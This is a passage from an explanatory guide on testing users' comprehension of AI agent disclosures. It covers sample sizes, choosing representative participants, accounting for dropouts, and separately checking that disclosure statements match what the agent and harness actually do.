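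The European test is much smaller. If 16 of 20 people answer correctly, the confidence interval runs from 58% to 92%, so about four in ten patients could still misunderstand the leaflet. A test of this size can find common faults quickly, since a mistake that a third of users make will almost certainly appear among 20 people, but it can't prove that 85% of users understand a disclosure.

Testing for rare but dangerous mistakes requires the largest samples. Five critical confusions among 100 people would barely pass the draft rule for safety symbols, if its limit applies to the observed share. But even two in 100 give a confidence interval that reaches 7%, so to show with 100 people that the true rate is below 5%, the developer would need to find no critical confusions. A mistake as serious as believing that Stop recalls a payment justifies testing more people or changing the product so that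 the mistake does no harm.

### Who should take part?

The participants should resemble the people who will use the agent, including those who find reading difficult. The FDA wants label studies to include people with low literacy and to report their results separately. It also wants companies to measure literacy directly, because years of education are a poor measure of it. The Commission suggests recruiting people who don't use written documents at work. If they can use a leaflet, it will probably be easy for everyone else.

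Comprehension can differ widely between groups of users. In the study by Ma and colleagues, 32.1% of parents with a graduate degree passed the quiz the first time, compared with 11.8% of those with a high school education or less. The researchers didn't design the study to compare these groups, so the figures are rough. Still, a developer who tested only people with graduate degrees could easily approve a screen that many users wouldn't understand.

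Doctors, nurses and pharmacists can't take part in tests of patient leaflets because they already know the subject. Developers of agents should likewise stay out of tests of disclosures, because they already know what a harness does. The 20 computer science students in the study by Pochampally and colleagues were a sensible group for exploring how people react to an agent, but testing them couldn't show whether a bakery owner would understand the same screen.

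For the invoice agent, the sample should include people who have never used an agent, people who use one every day, and people who read the screen on a phone or in their second language. The developer needs enough people in each group to report its results separately. With only 20 beginners in a sample of 200, the overall score could be 90% even if half of the beginners failed.

The results should also include people who give up. Of the 1,207 people who started the study by Ma and colleagues, 914 didn't finish, and most of those left near the beginning. If a long disclosure drives away the least patient users, results from only those who remain will make it look clearer and less annoying than it is.

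### A clear line can be false

Comprehension tests can show that users believe a disclosure, but not that the disclosure is true. Suppose 95% of participants correctly take "The agent cannot open your other files" to mean that their medical letters are safe. If an old setting still lets the agent open the folder containing those letters, these participants are wrong, and the few who misunderstood the line and moved their letters elsewhere are better protected.

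The developer therefore has to test accuracy separately, and can do so without participants. For the invoice task, this means checking each line against what the agent and the harness really do:

- For the data in scope, the developer changes a file after approval and checks that the harness notices.
- For the readable data, the agent tries to open a test file in Medical.
- For side effects, the developer runs many tasks and looks in the logs for changes or messages that the disclosure didn't mention.
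- For time and cost, the developer checks how often the real figures fall within the stated range.
- For the limits of cancelling, the developer presses Stop at random moments, then looks in the Sent folder and counts the renamed files.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tests users and software separately. Its user study assumed that the consequences shown on the screen were correct. The researchers then tested the software that had to find those consequences, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. In the other cases, even an attentive user would have had no warning to read.

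A product should also be judged on accuracy and comprehension together. If a line is true in 90% of tasks and 88% of users understand it, only about 79% of users will both understand it and be correctly informed. In the 10% of tasks where the line is false, clearer wording leads more people to rely on false information. The developer should therefore check that a line is accurate before spending money on making it persuasive, and repeat the check whenever the agent, its tools or its default settings change.
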